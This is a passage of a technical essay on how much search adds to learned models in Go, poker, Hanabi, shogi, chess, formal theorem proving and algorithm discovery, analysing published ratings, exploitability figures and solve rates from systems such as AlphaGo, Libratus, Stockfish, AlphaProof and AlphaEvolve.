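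Part of this decline may come from running the search in parallel. Threads that start at the same time can't use one another's results, and AlphaGo has to steer them away from exploring the same moves. More time on the same hardware might therefore have helped more than extra machines. The tables don't show whether it would have, because the single-machine version has the same rating, 2,890, at two seconds per move as at five.

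A better evaluator added more strength than a large increase in hardware. Adding the value network to a single-machine search that already used the policy network and simulated games raised the rating by 474 points, compared with 278 points from using 35 times as many GPUs.

### AlphaGo Zero and the strength left in the weights

Two years later, the gap between playing with and without search was even larger. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's final network at 3,055 when it played the move with the highest policy probability, without search. The same network rated 5,185 with search, on a single machine with five seconds per move.

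As with AlphaZero, this gap of 2,130 points isn't purely the gain from adding search after training, because search was also used to train the network. The final version learned from 29 million games of self-play over about 40 days. At 1,600 simulations per move and about 150 moves per game, that is roughly seven trillion simulations. The gap therefore understates what search contributed overall, but it may overstate what the same search would add to another network, partly because the researchers had tuned the search settings using a network from an earlier run. The increase from AlphaGo's 1,373 points to AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 therefore doesn't show that search itself had become more valuable.

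By 2017, AlphaGo Zero's network could play almost as well without search as the 2015 version of AlphaGo had with a large search at every move. The 2015 version, which beat the European champion Fan Hui using 176 GPUs, rated 3,144 in the same tournament. On those ratings, AlphaGo Zero's network would score about 37% against it using a single evaluation per move.

In Go, search made a level of play possible about two years before a network could nearly match it without search. Training on search results was only part of the reason the network caught up. In tests with search, a newer network design added more than 600 rating points, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more. The ratings come from games against other programs, and those games didn't expose the blind spots that researchers later found in strong Go programs.

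### Search with hidden cards

In Go, both players see the whole board, but a poker player can't see the opponent's cards, so a poker program has no single known position to search from. The best decision can also depend on situations that never came up in play.

In an imperfect-information game, a player's best strategy can depend on the value of an option that the opponent turned down. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin toss that only the first player sees. If the first player sells the coin, they gain 50 cents if it landed heads and lose 50 cents if it landed tails. Otherwise, the second player guesses how it landed, and the first player gains $1 if the guess is wrong and loses $1 if it is right. The second player should guess heads 25% of the time, because then the first player gains nothing by refusing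 to sell. If the two selling prices were swapped, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the payoffs for guessing would be the same.

Poker programs deal with this in two stages. Before play, the program computes a blueprint, which is a strategy for a simplified game that treats similar hands alike. During play, it models the rest of the round in more detail and solves that model. The model lets the opponent take the payoff the blueprint predicts instead of playing on, so the program can't improve its results against some hands by giving away too much to others. In one test of a method without this protection, search made the strategy nearly ten times as exploitable.

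Exploitability is the amount a strategy loses, compared with perfect play, to an opponent who knows it and responds perfectly. Brown and Sandholm measured it in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. They used three simplified forms of Texas hold'em and tried nine search methods. The figures below are for the method that did best with a 200-bucket blueprint.

| Game | 200 buckets, no search | 200 buckets, with search | Largest blueprint tested, no search |
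|---|---|---|---|
| Small game ending at the flop | 88.7 | 9.6 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) |
| Large game ending at the flop | 283.7 | 49.1 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) |
| Game ending at the turn | 684.6 | 113.3 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) |

Search reduced exploitability by a factor of about six to nine. In the two games that end at the flop, when three shared cards are on the table, adding search helped slightly less than using 150 times as many buckets. In the game that ends at the turn, one card later, it helped far more than using 100 times as many buckets.

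### Noam Brown's 100,000-fold estimate

Noam Brown has often used poker to argue for search. In an interview on the podcast No Priors, he described a 2015 match in which Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to four professionals. Claudico had trained for two months on about a thousand processors but played almost instantly, while the humans stopped to think about difficult hands. Brown then worked out that adding search would have helped as much as making the model and its training about 100,000 times larger. In the first three years of his PhD, he had scaled them up by about 100 times.

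Brown's 2026 lecture slides cite the 2017 paper for this comparison and describe the game as medium-sized. Of the games in the paper's tables, only the turn game could support such a large number, but its largest blueprint has only 100 times as many buckets as its smallest. The 100,000 figure therefore appears to be an extrapolation.

The result depends on how the data are extrapolated. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 buckets lowered exploitability by about 120 units. If each further tenfold increase lowered it by the same amount, a blueprint without search would need about 9,000 times as many buckets as the smallest one to match search. If each lowered it by 29%, the average reduction per tenfold increase across the three blueprints, it would need about 180,000 times as many. Brown's figure lies between these. The number of useful buckets also has a hard limit, because the turn game has about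 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets. With 276,000 times as many buckets as the smallest blueprint, every situation would have its own. In the flop games, the limit is about 6,400 times as many.

The choice of search method matters just as much. An earlier method, called Resolving, lowered exploitability in the turn game from 684.6 to 454.9, only slightly more than using ten times as many buckets would. With the same blueprint, search was therefore equivalent to using from about ten to perhaps 100,000 times as many buckets, depending on the method. A researcher who had tried only Resolving would have greatly underestimated how much search could improve the blueprint.

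Brown's estimate is a plausible order of magnitude for one simplified poker game with the best search method available. It is so large partly because adding buckets worked poorly in that game. It also compares search with blueprint size and leaves out the computation search uses during play, so it doesn't mean that a unit of computation used for search is worth 100,000 units used for training. Brown compares buckets to the parameters of a neural network, but the poker data don't show that the same ratio would hold for one. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the notes to a later interview with Brown, gives a lower range, equating one unit of test-time compute with a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in size.

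### Libratus, Pluribus and Hanabi

Brown spent most of the year after that analysis working on search. The resulting program, Libratus, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm call their search techniques a key component of it. Its predecessor, Claudico, had lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. The improvement is consistent with their measurements, but the blueprint and the opponents also changed, so the matches don't measure the gain from search alone.

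Search during play didn't have to use much hardware. Pluribus, the 2019 successor to Libratus for six-player poker, beat a group of professionals over 10,000 hands while running on 28 processor cores, compared with 1,200 for Libratus. It searched a limited number of moves ahead instead of solving the rest of the hand. Pluribus cost less than $150 to train, compared with about $100,000 for Libratus. Estimates of Libratus's computation range from 3 million core hours for training to about 15 million (Fortune, 2019). Either way, the saving can't be attributed to search, because Brown and Sandholm had changed the design in several substantial ways.

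Search has also helped in Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, give one another limited hints, and can score at most 25 points. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes two search methods that start with a policy all the players have agreed to follow. In the simpler method, one player considers the hands it might be holding, simulates the rest of the game after each possible move with everyone else following the policy, and chooses the move with the best average result. Search improved every policy tested. The best combination of policy and search method, in which all the players searched, averaged 24.61 points, compared with a previous record of 24.08, which more than halved the gap to a perfect score.

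Each of these methods relied on special features of its game. AlphaGo could simulate any sequence of moves exactly, the poker programs could solve a model of the remaining hand, and the Hanabi players knew the policy their partners would follow. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown described extra computation in poker and Go as "always relatively domain specific" and said that finding a general method for language models was a big open question.

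## What happened when chess and shogi engines were given a learned evaluator?

AlphaGo's developers added search to networks they had already trained. Chess and shogi engines had fast, refined search for decades before they were given a learned evaluator, so their history helps show how much a better evaluator adds to a search that already works.

### Learned evaluation in shogi

The move to learned evaluation began in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Hoki and Kaneko (2014) explain in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search* that material matters less in shogi than in chess, and a program's strength depends more on how well it evaluates positions.

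Hoki began developing a program called Bonanza in 2004, and it won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006. Bonanza learned its evaluation from records of expert games. In each position, a shallow search scored the expert's move and every alternative, and training then adjusted the weights to reduce the sum, over all the alternatives, of

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*a*(*s*<sub>expert</sub> − *s*<sub>other</sub>)</sup>)

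Here *s* is the score after search and *a* is a positive constant. Each term is close to 1 if the alternative scores much higher than the expert's move and close to 0 if it scores much lower. The full version had more than 40 million weights, most of them for arrangements of a king and two other pieces.

Hoki and Kaneko measured the gain from learned evaluation in shogi with the search fixed at 400,000 positions per move. They started from an evaluator that only counted material and trained it to score each piece's position relative to the king. Its win rate against GPS Shogi, a program with a mostly hand-tuned evaluation, rose from 11% to 59%, a gain of about 410 Elo. A larger evaluator that also scored arrangements of a king and two other pieces won 84% of games against the smaller one when both searched eight moves deep, although it was trained with a search only one move deep, plus captures.

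GPS Shogi switched to a variant of this training method in 2009 and won that year's championship. From then until 2013, no program with a handcrafted evaluation finished in the top five. In chess, the same method only moderately improved Crafty, an open-source engine whose evaluation was already well tuned.

### How NNUE works

Bonanza's evaluator adds up its weights, so a given arrangement of pieces contributes the same amount in every position. Nasu (2018) points out in *EUNN* that an arrangement can be useful in one situation and worthless in another. A neural network can represent this, but the large networks that other shogi developers had tried needed graphics processors. Apart from AlphaZero, which used specialised hardware, no program with such a network had matched the top shogi engines.

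Nasu designed a network for ordinary processors and named it NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network" (the initials are reversed). He chose its size so that an engine could examine about as many positions per second as with the older evaluators. He published no tests of its strength, but according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *NNUE*, the engines that adopted it included the winner and runner-up of the 2019 world championship.

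cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), an article on a mathematics blog, explains the chess version.

1. **Inputs.** Each input is a yes-or-no fact about a king and one other piece, such as "my king is on e1 and my knight is on g1". There are 41,024 inputs for each king, but at most 30 are true at once, because the board never holds more than 30 other pieces.
2. **First layer.** Each input has its own list of 256 learned numbers. Adding the lists for all the true inputs gives a 256-number summary of the position from that king's point of view.
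3. **Update.** When the knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the list for the knight on g1 and adds the list for the knight on f3. A capture requires one more subtraction. Only a king move forces the program to rebuild a summary from scratch.
4. **Remaining layers.** The two summaries, 512 numbers in all, pass through two layers of 32 units each to produce a single score. These layers have only about 17,500 parameters, compared with 10.5 million in the first layer.

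The network uses 8-bit and 16-bit integers instead of decimal fractions, and an ordinary processor can operate on many of them with one instruction. The design suits tree search because each new position differs from the last by a single move.

As cp4space notes, producing the search scores that Stockfish's first networks learned from took far more computation than the training itself.

### What Stockfish gained

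The network slowed Stockfish from about 100 million positions per second to 50 million. Stockfish's developers played the new evaluation against the old one to test whether the extra accuracy made up for the lost speed, before adding the network to the engine's code in August 2020.

| Time for each player | Threads | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 1 | 60,000 | 24,193 | 27,264 | 8,543 | 92.8 ± 2.1 |
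| 20 seconds, plus 0.2 per move | 8 | 40,000 | 12,756 | 24,567 | 2,677 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |

Both versions had the same amount of time, so these gains already account for the slower evaluation. The second gain looks slightly smaller only because more games were drawn. With more computation, the new version won 4.8 times as many games as it lost, compared with 2.8 times in the faster test. These were very short games between two versions of one engine, so they don't show how much the network would add in long games against other opponents.

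The network's slower speed was still a drawback. A code change from the same day, recorded in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, used the network only when material was fairly even and used the faster handwritten evaluation for other positions.

According to Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 Elo stronger than its predecessor, though that figure includes every other change since the previous version. The handwritten evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network when the developers removed it in August 2023, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The gain measured in the 2020 tests was only about a third of that difference. Better networks account for some of the increase. The Stockfish team credits its collaboration with the developers of a rival engine, Leela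 Chess Zero, for part of the improved accuracy in version 14.

### Leela's larger network and slower search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. It uses Monte Carlo tree search and a much larger network than Stockfish with NNUE. In cp4space's comparison, it examined about 40,000 positions per second, roughly 1,250 times fewer than Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) describes a network with 191 million parameters that needs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations for each position.

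Stockfish and Leela met in the finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship, where they play each opening twice, once with each colour. In Season 23, Leela won 2 of these pairs and lost 19. In Seasons 24 and 25, after improvements to its network, it won 5 and lost 9. In 2025, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* still described Stockfish as the strongest chess engine. The matches don't cleanly measure the trade-off between speed and accuracy, because Leela runs best on GPUs and Stockfish on CPUs.

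In some positions, no practical amount of search makes up for a mistaken evaluator. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent can't break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as an easy win, and its evaluation stayed winning for more than 100 moves. Searching ahead didn't help because its evaluator misjudged the later positions too. The game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers' network, without any search, gave the only drawing move a probability of 93% and rated a draw the most likely result.

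### Chess without search

If a better network can replace some search, a good enough one might replace all of it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion scores and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the scores. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the best, without considering the opponent's replies.

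The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs there, its rating was only 2,299. The researchers suggest this may be partly because humans tend to resign lost games while programs play on, and the network sometimes fails to finish off a won position. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also had some help from search, because when its five best moves all looked certain to win, the researchers checked them with Stockfish and could let Stockfish choose among them.

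They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search, which gives a clearer comparison.

| Network | Policy only | Value only | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela (T82 network) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

A small search added 478 Elo to AlphaZero's value network and nearly as much, 440, to Leela's stronger one. Both networks had trained with search, as AlphaGo Zero's had.

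The 270-million-parameter network was rated 2,299 in this tournament, 412 points below the version of Stockfish it had learned from. That version split its time equally among the legal moves, using a total of about 1.5 seconds per position. When Stockfish spent the same 1.5 seconds on a single search, it could concentrate on the promising moves, and its rating rose from 2,711 to 2,935.

Leela Chess Zero's developers replied within weeks with *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), which compares their networks with DeepMind's on difficult chess puzzles, without search. Leela's newest network, BT4, solved more puzzles with its policy alone than DeepMind's network did by scoring every legal move. The DeepMind results came from a chart in the original paper, so the networks may not have been tested on exactly the same puzzles.

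Monroe and Chalmers then trained a network of similar size on 500 million games that an earlier Leela-style network had played against itself with search. Using only its policy, the new network reached a rating of 2,347 with about a thirtieth of the computation per move that DeepMind's network used. Small differences between these ratings mean little. AlphaZero's policy network is rated 1,620 in Monroe and Chalmers' table and 1,777 in Ruoss and colleagues', even though DeepMind's network is rated 2,299 in both.

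*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied BT4's policy network and reported that the network won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. This is weak evidence of grandmaster strength, because a player only 200 points stronger than the opponent would win five games in a row about a quarter of the time, if none were drawn.

Schultz and colleagues added search to their board-game language model. The model played better both with a separate tree search (external planning) and when it wrote out the search tree itself (internal planning). It reached grandmaster level in chess while considering about as many moves per decision as a human grandmaster.

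### Modern engines on old hardware

Chess also shows how much stronger existing computers could have played with better software. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an online article from August 2020, estimates how slow a computer could be and still play at world-champion level with a modern engine. The author used Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with a handwritten evaluation, and simulated slower computers by limiting the number of positions it could search. Stockfish 8 matched Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips to beat him.

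A follow-up by the same author, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeated the test using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors and moved the date to 1997. Engines of the time didn't reach that level on personal computers until about 2006. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the same year for the first engine rated above the best human.

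The second article's own figures suggest a date earlier than 1997. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could examine about 6,200 positions per second, or 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move used to calibrate the ratings. Stockfish 8 rated about 2,980 when it examined that many positions per move. Both dates are approximate, because the ratings come from games between programs and aren't directly comparable with Kasparov's.

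The same experiment shows how quickly the returns from search diminish for one fixed evaluator.

| Positions searched per move | Elo of Stockfish 8 | Gain from eight times as many positions |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1,903 | |
| 34,100 | 2,716 | 813 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 314 |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 210 |
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 62 |

Some of these figures come from only 100 games per step, but the decline is far larger than the likely error. A developer who compared only the last two rows would conclude that search hardly mattered, and comparing only the first two would lead them to expect far too much from a faster computer.

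*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* first reports a match on a modern computer between Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, and a current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the match didn't show how much weaker it was. The author then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. In fast games, the older version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one, while affordable processors had become only about eight times faster over the same period. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computation closed 189 points of the rating gap, which was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests. By these figures, better software accounts for 50% to 70% of the improvement.

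Some of the software gains may depend on modern hardware. Paul Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes testing this by running old and new engines on both old and new machines. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Leela would reach about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, but that Stockfish 8 would reach the same rating with about half the computation.

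The old-hardware tests also leave out the computation needed to develop the software. A mid-1990s computer could have run Stockfish 8, but the engine's developers improved it by testing changes in thousands of games at a time, which would have been far slower on 1990s computers. Training a network like NNUE would have been harder still, because NNUE learned from the results of millions of searches.

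## What has search added to automated theorem proving and algorithm discovery?

Search is best suited to theorem proving and to discovering algorithms that a computer can score exactly. With an exact checker, a prover can search for days without risk of accepting a wrong proof.

### What an exact checker guarantees

A Lean proof can be trusted as long as the kernel that checks it is correct, no matter how large or unreliable the system that wrote it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes formal verification as especially important for AI mathematics because a small trusted kernel gives a much stronger guarantee of correctness.

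In chess, more search doesn't help if the evaluator misjudges the later positions too, as Stockfish did with Leela's fortress. In theorem proving, the learned evaluator only guides the search. A bad estimate can waste time or cause the search to miss a proof, but it can't make an invalid proof valid.

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Hubert and colleagues, who developed AlphaProof, found errors in miniF2F, a standard set of high-school competition problems written in Lean. Some statements were false, and others had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can "solve" a problem with contradictory assumptions without doing the intended mathematics. A longer search has more chances to find the contradiction.

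The kernel also rejects a proof that lacks one step just as it rejects a hopeless one, so the prover needs a learned value function to estimate how much work remains.

### One proof search, step by step

Suppose AlphaProof has to prove that for any number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*. The key step below comes from Hubert and colleagues' illustration of the system, but the numerical estimates are invented.

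1. **State.** Lean lists what is known (*n* is a natural number) and the goal (a prime greater than *n*).
2. **Candidate tactics.** A tactic is a short command that changes the state. Lean has no fixed list of legal moves, so the policy writes tactics as text, six at a time. One might be to argue by induction on *n*, and another to let *p* be the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1.
3. **Checked step.** Lean runs each tactic and rejects any that fail. The second tactic leaves two goals, to show that *p* is prime and that *p* is greater than *n*.
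4. **Value estimate.** The network estimates how many more tactics each goal needs. Suppose it estimates two for the first goal and five for the second. For the induction, it estimates a total of 30.
5. **Backup.** The proof needs both goals, so AlphaProof uses the estimate for the harder one. Five steps plus the tactic already applied make six, and the search passes this total back to the starting state.

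AlphaProof converts an estimate that a proof will take *T* steps into a score of 0.99<sup>*T*−1</sup>. In proving that there is always a prime larger than *n*, the tactic of taking a prime factor *p* of *n*! + 1 scores 0.95, and induction scores 0.75. As in AlphaGo Zero, the search adds an exploration bonus to each score before choosing where to look next. The prime-factor tactic leaves two goals, showing that *p* is prime and that *p* is larger than *n*. The search favours the second, which is harder, because proving the easy one is useless if the other can't be proved. The harder goal has a short proof. If *p* were no larger than *n*, it would divide *n*!, and since it also divides *n*! + 1, it would have to divide 1.

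AlphaProof never commits to a proof step, so it can keep one search tree for the whole attempt and return to any earlier state, whereas a Go program has to play a move and then search again from the new position.

The search settings that Hubert and colleagues published also show how a longer search makes up for gaps in the policy. The exploration bonus barely depends on the policy's probabilities. A tactic with one-hundredth the probability of another still gets about 98% of the other's bonus. The policy therefore matters mainly because it determines which tactics enter the tree. A state gets a second batch of six tactics only after about 2,150 visits and a third after about 6,800, so a short search never reaches most of the alternatives.

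### Early provers

OpenAI's GPT-f (2020) used a language model to predict the next proof step as text. A later version also trained on proofs it had found itself, a form of expert iteration. HyperTree Proof Search (2022) used a more elaborate tree that, like AlphaProof's, could split a proof into separate goals. Hubert and colleagues list best miniF2F results of 36.6% for GPT-f with expert iteration and 41.0% for HyperTree Proof Search. They give no computing budget for either, so the difference could come from the search, the model or more computation.

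AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, combines a language model that suggests extra points and lines to draw in a geometry problem with a symbolic program that works out what follows from them. The symbolic program alone solved 14 of 30 Olympiad problems. AlphaGeometry solved 21 when its search kept the eight most promising sequences of additions at once, and 25 when it kept 512. A narrow search was therefore enough for most of the improvement, and making it 64 times wider added four problems.

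### How much AlphaProof gains from a longer search

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written mathematics. For the main stage of reinforcement learning, a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems into 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong. On a test of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator succeeded 60% of the time. But AlphaProof could still learn from mistranslated statements by trying to prove or disprove them.

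This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one Google AI processor running for a day), and the translation took another 100,000. Training made the search far more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, which earlier versions couldn't match even with many more simulations.

Hubert and colleagues tested the trained system with four budgets. The Olympiad set contains 258 past problems, none of them in geometry, and the Putnam set contains 189 problems from a university competition.

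| Method | Average computation per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The first two rows use the same weights, so the difference between them comes from search. With 360 times as much computation, AlphaProof solved 10.5 percentage points more of the Olympiad problems and 11.5 points more of the Putnam problems, or a little over four points for each tenfold increase. Even the two-minute runs used a tree search, so these figures don't measure the total gain from search. On miniF2F the gain was only 1.4 points, but AlphaProof had already solved nearly all of its problems.

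The trained network made a larger difference than the longer search. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a strong open prover from 2025, solved 5.3% of the same Putnam problems in its best reported result. AlphaProof solved more than five times as many using two TPU-minutes per problem.

The average also combines large and small gains from different subjects. The longer search raised the solve rate on Olympiad number theory from 38.6% to 61.3%, but on combinatorics only from 11.2% to 13.5%. Both subjects had an exact checker, but search apparently helped much more where the network could already propose useful steps.

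### Training on variants of a problem

When tree search doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof can keep training. Gemini writes variants of the problem, guided by a collection of 791 examples. Some are simpler or more general versions, and others are intermediate results that might help with the proof. Gemini then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof repeats its reinforcement learning on the variants and the original problem. Proofs of easier variants become training data, so the network can improve even while it still fails on the original.

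This method solved 14.6 percentage points more of the Olympiad problems and 16.7 points more of the Putnam problems than 12 TPU-hours of tree search did, but it used 1,000 times as much computation. If tree search had kept gaining at its earlier rate for each tenfold increase in computation, it would have reached about 56% on the Olympiad set and 53% on the Putnam set, two or three points below the results with training. Hubert and colleagues didn't report a tree search that large, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from training and how much from the extra computation.

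Some evidence suggests that gains from search alone would have slowed. On the 18 linear algebra problems in the Putnam set, the 360-fold increase in search only raised the solve rate from 16.5% to 16.7%, while training on variants raised it to 38.9%. Hubert and colleagues say that training on variants often solves problems that a larger tree search can't. This is plausible, because training can teach the policy to propose steps it would otherwise almost never try.

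The 258 Olympiad problems took 500 TPU-days each, or about 129,000 TPU-days in total, which is more than the main stage of reinforcement learning that produced AlphaProof took.

### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand as soon as the competition released them. DeepMind had already stopped training AlphaProof and frozen its settings.

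Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a certain property. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and AlphaProof tried to rule out the wrong ones by disproving them, searching for up to 10 minutes per candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

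AlphaProof then proved all three problems, including Problem 6, which only five human contestants solved, after two to three days of training on variants of each. It failed on both combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. All 21 of AlphaProof's points depended on training at test time, so a test limited to the human time allowance would have made the system look much less capable.

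### The provers of 2025 and 2026

Later provers have scored higher on competition problems, but the headline results rarely separate the model's contribution from that of its search. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several of these results. Seed-Prover 1.5, which learned during training to call external tools, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition. AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Harmonic's Aristotle, which combines Monte Carlo tree search over Lean proofs with informal reasoning in ordinary language, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad.

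We can't rank the methods by these scores. Seed-Prover is one problem short of a perfect score, and a system that solves every problem can't show further gains from search. Comparing them would require each model's results at several budgets, like those for AlphaProof.

Some systems search without an exact checker. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes a method for the Chinese company's M3 model, which writes proofs in ordinary language. M3 writes a population of proofs, criticises and repairs them over several rounds, and chooses one through a tournament. The paper separates the quality of the best of several attempts from how reliably the system returns a good proof as its only answer, two abilities that a single score combines. Training improves the best attempt, and search helps the system reliably return a proof of that quality. According to Feedbagel's *MaxProof*, which reproduces the paper's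 abstract, M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 Olympiad problems and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, both above the human gold-medal threshold.

MaxProof's judge is a learned verifier designed to accept few wrong proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2, an open model from late 2025, also uses a trained judge for natural-language proofs. Their success shows that search over proofs can work without Lean, but a judge that accepts even a few wrong proofs is a bigger problem when there are more candidates.

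An exact checker is most useful for open problems, because nobody has an answer key. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov, Shirobokov and colleagues, 2026) autonomously solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its developers ran the full system on all 353 Erdős problems in a public collection of formal statements. Most remained unsolved, but the developers didn't have to read hundreds of failed proofs to find the successful ones. Much of the cost went into finding the tractable problems, so the cost of the successful runs alone understates the cost of the discoveries.

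In the same work, AlphaProof used about 27.5 TPU-hours per problem, which cost about $60. At that hourly rate, the 500 TPU-days per problem in the earlier tests would cost roughly $26,000.

### Searching over programs

Systems can also search for a program that constructs a mathematical object or performs a task. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, combines a language model with an evolutionary search and an automatic evaluator, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* explains. The system gives the model some of the best programs so far, and the model writes a new one. The evaluator runs and scores it, and the system keeps good programs for later rounds.

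One problem FunSearch worked on was finding large cap sets. In eight dimensions, the points are the 6,561 possible lists of eight numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a selection of these points with no three on a line, where lines can wrap around the edges of the grid. FunSearch found one with 512 points; the previous record was 496. Checking it is easy because any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer only has to confirm that the third point is missing for each of 130,816 pairs. By contrast, there are 2<sup>6,561</sup> possible selections.

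A score gives the search more guidance than Lean's yes-or-no result. A program that produces 490 points is better than one that produces 480, so the search can build on it even though neither breaks the record. But a high score doesn't prove that no better program exists.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same idea to longer programs and uses stronger language models. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, Strassen's algorithm from 1969 applied twice, needs 49. Anyone can check with exact algebra that the new method gives the right product for all such matrices. Hubert and colleagues note that agents related to AlphaZero had already discovered faster algorithms for matrix multiplication and sorting, but those agents had to train for each task.

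FunSearch and AlphaEvolve left their language models' weights unchanged, so their discoveries are unusually direct evidence of latent capability. The models could already write the necessary pieces of code, and repeated selection assembled them into results that nobody had obtained from a single answer. A better model also reduced the search needed. FunSearch typically used millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needed only thousands, although the two systems didn't work on the same set of problems.

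### The proofs of autumn 2026

AI systems produced far more important mathematical results in autumn 2026. On October 6, OpenAI published a broad range of new results from an unreleased model, along with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT, a basic problem about whether a logical formula can be made true, requires time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

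A finished proof doesn't show how the system found it. The same Lean file could come from a tree search, thousands of parallel attempts or one long line of reasoning. To show what search added, a developer would also have to report how often the model succeeded with less search.

The available information about the refutation covers the result and how it was checked more than how it was discovered. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and explains how outside experts will help people understand them. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that AI models wrote the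 Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. None of this shows how the model found the algorithm, so the refutation isn't evidence for or against the role of search.

More is known about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which strictly limits how far the number of primes can stray from its predicted value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20 and credited it to his work with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports his account that he guided the work from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This account describes a long collaboration in which a person chose much of the direction. It doesn't establish how much computation Claude used for each suggestion or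 whether it compared many alternatives first, so the role of search is unclear here too.

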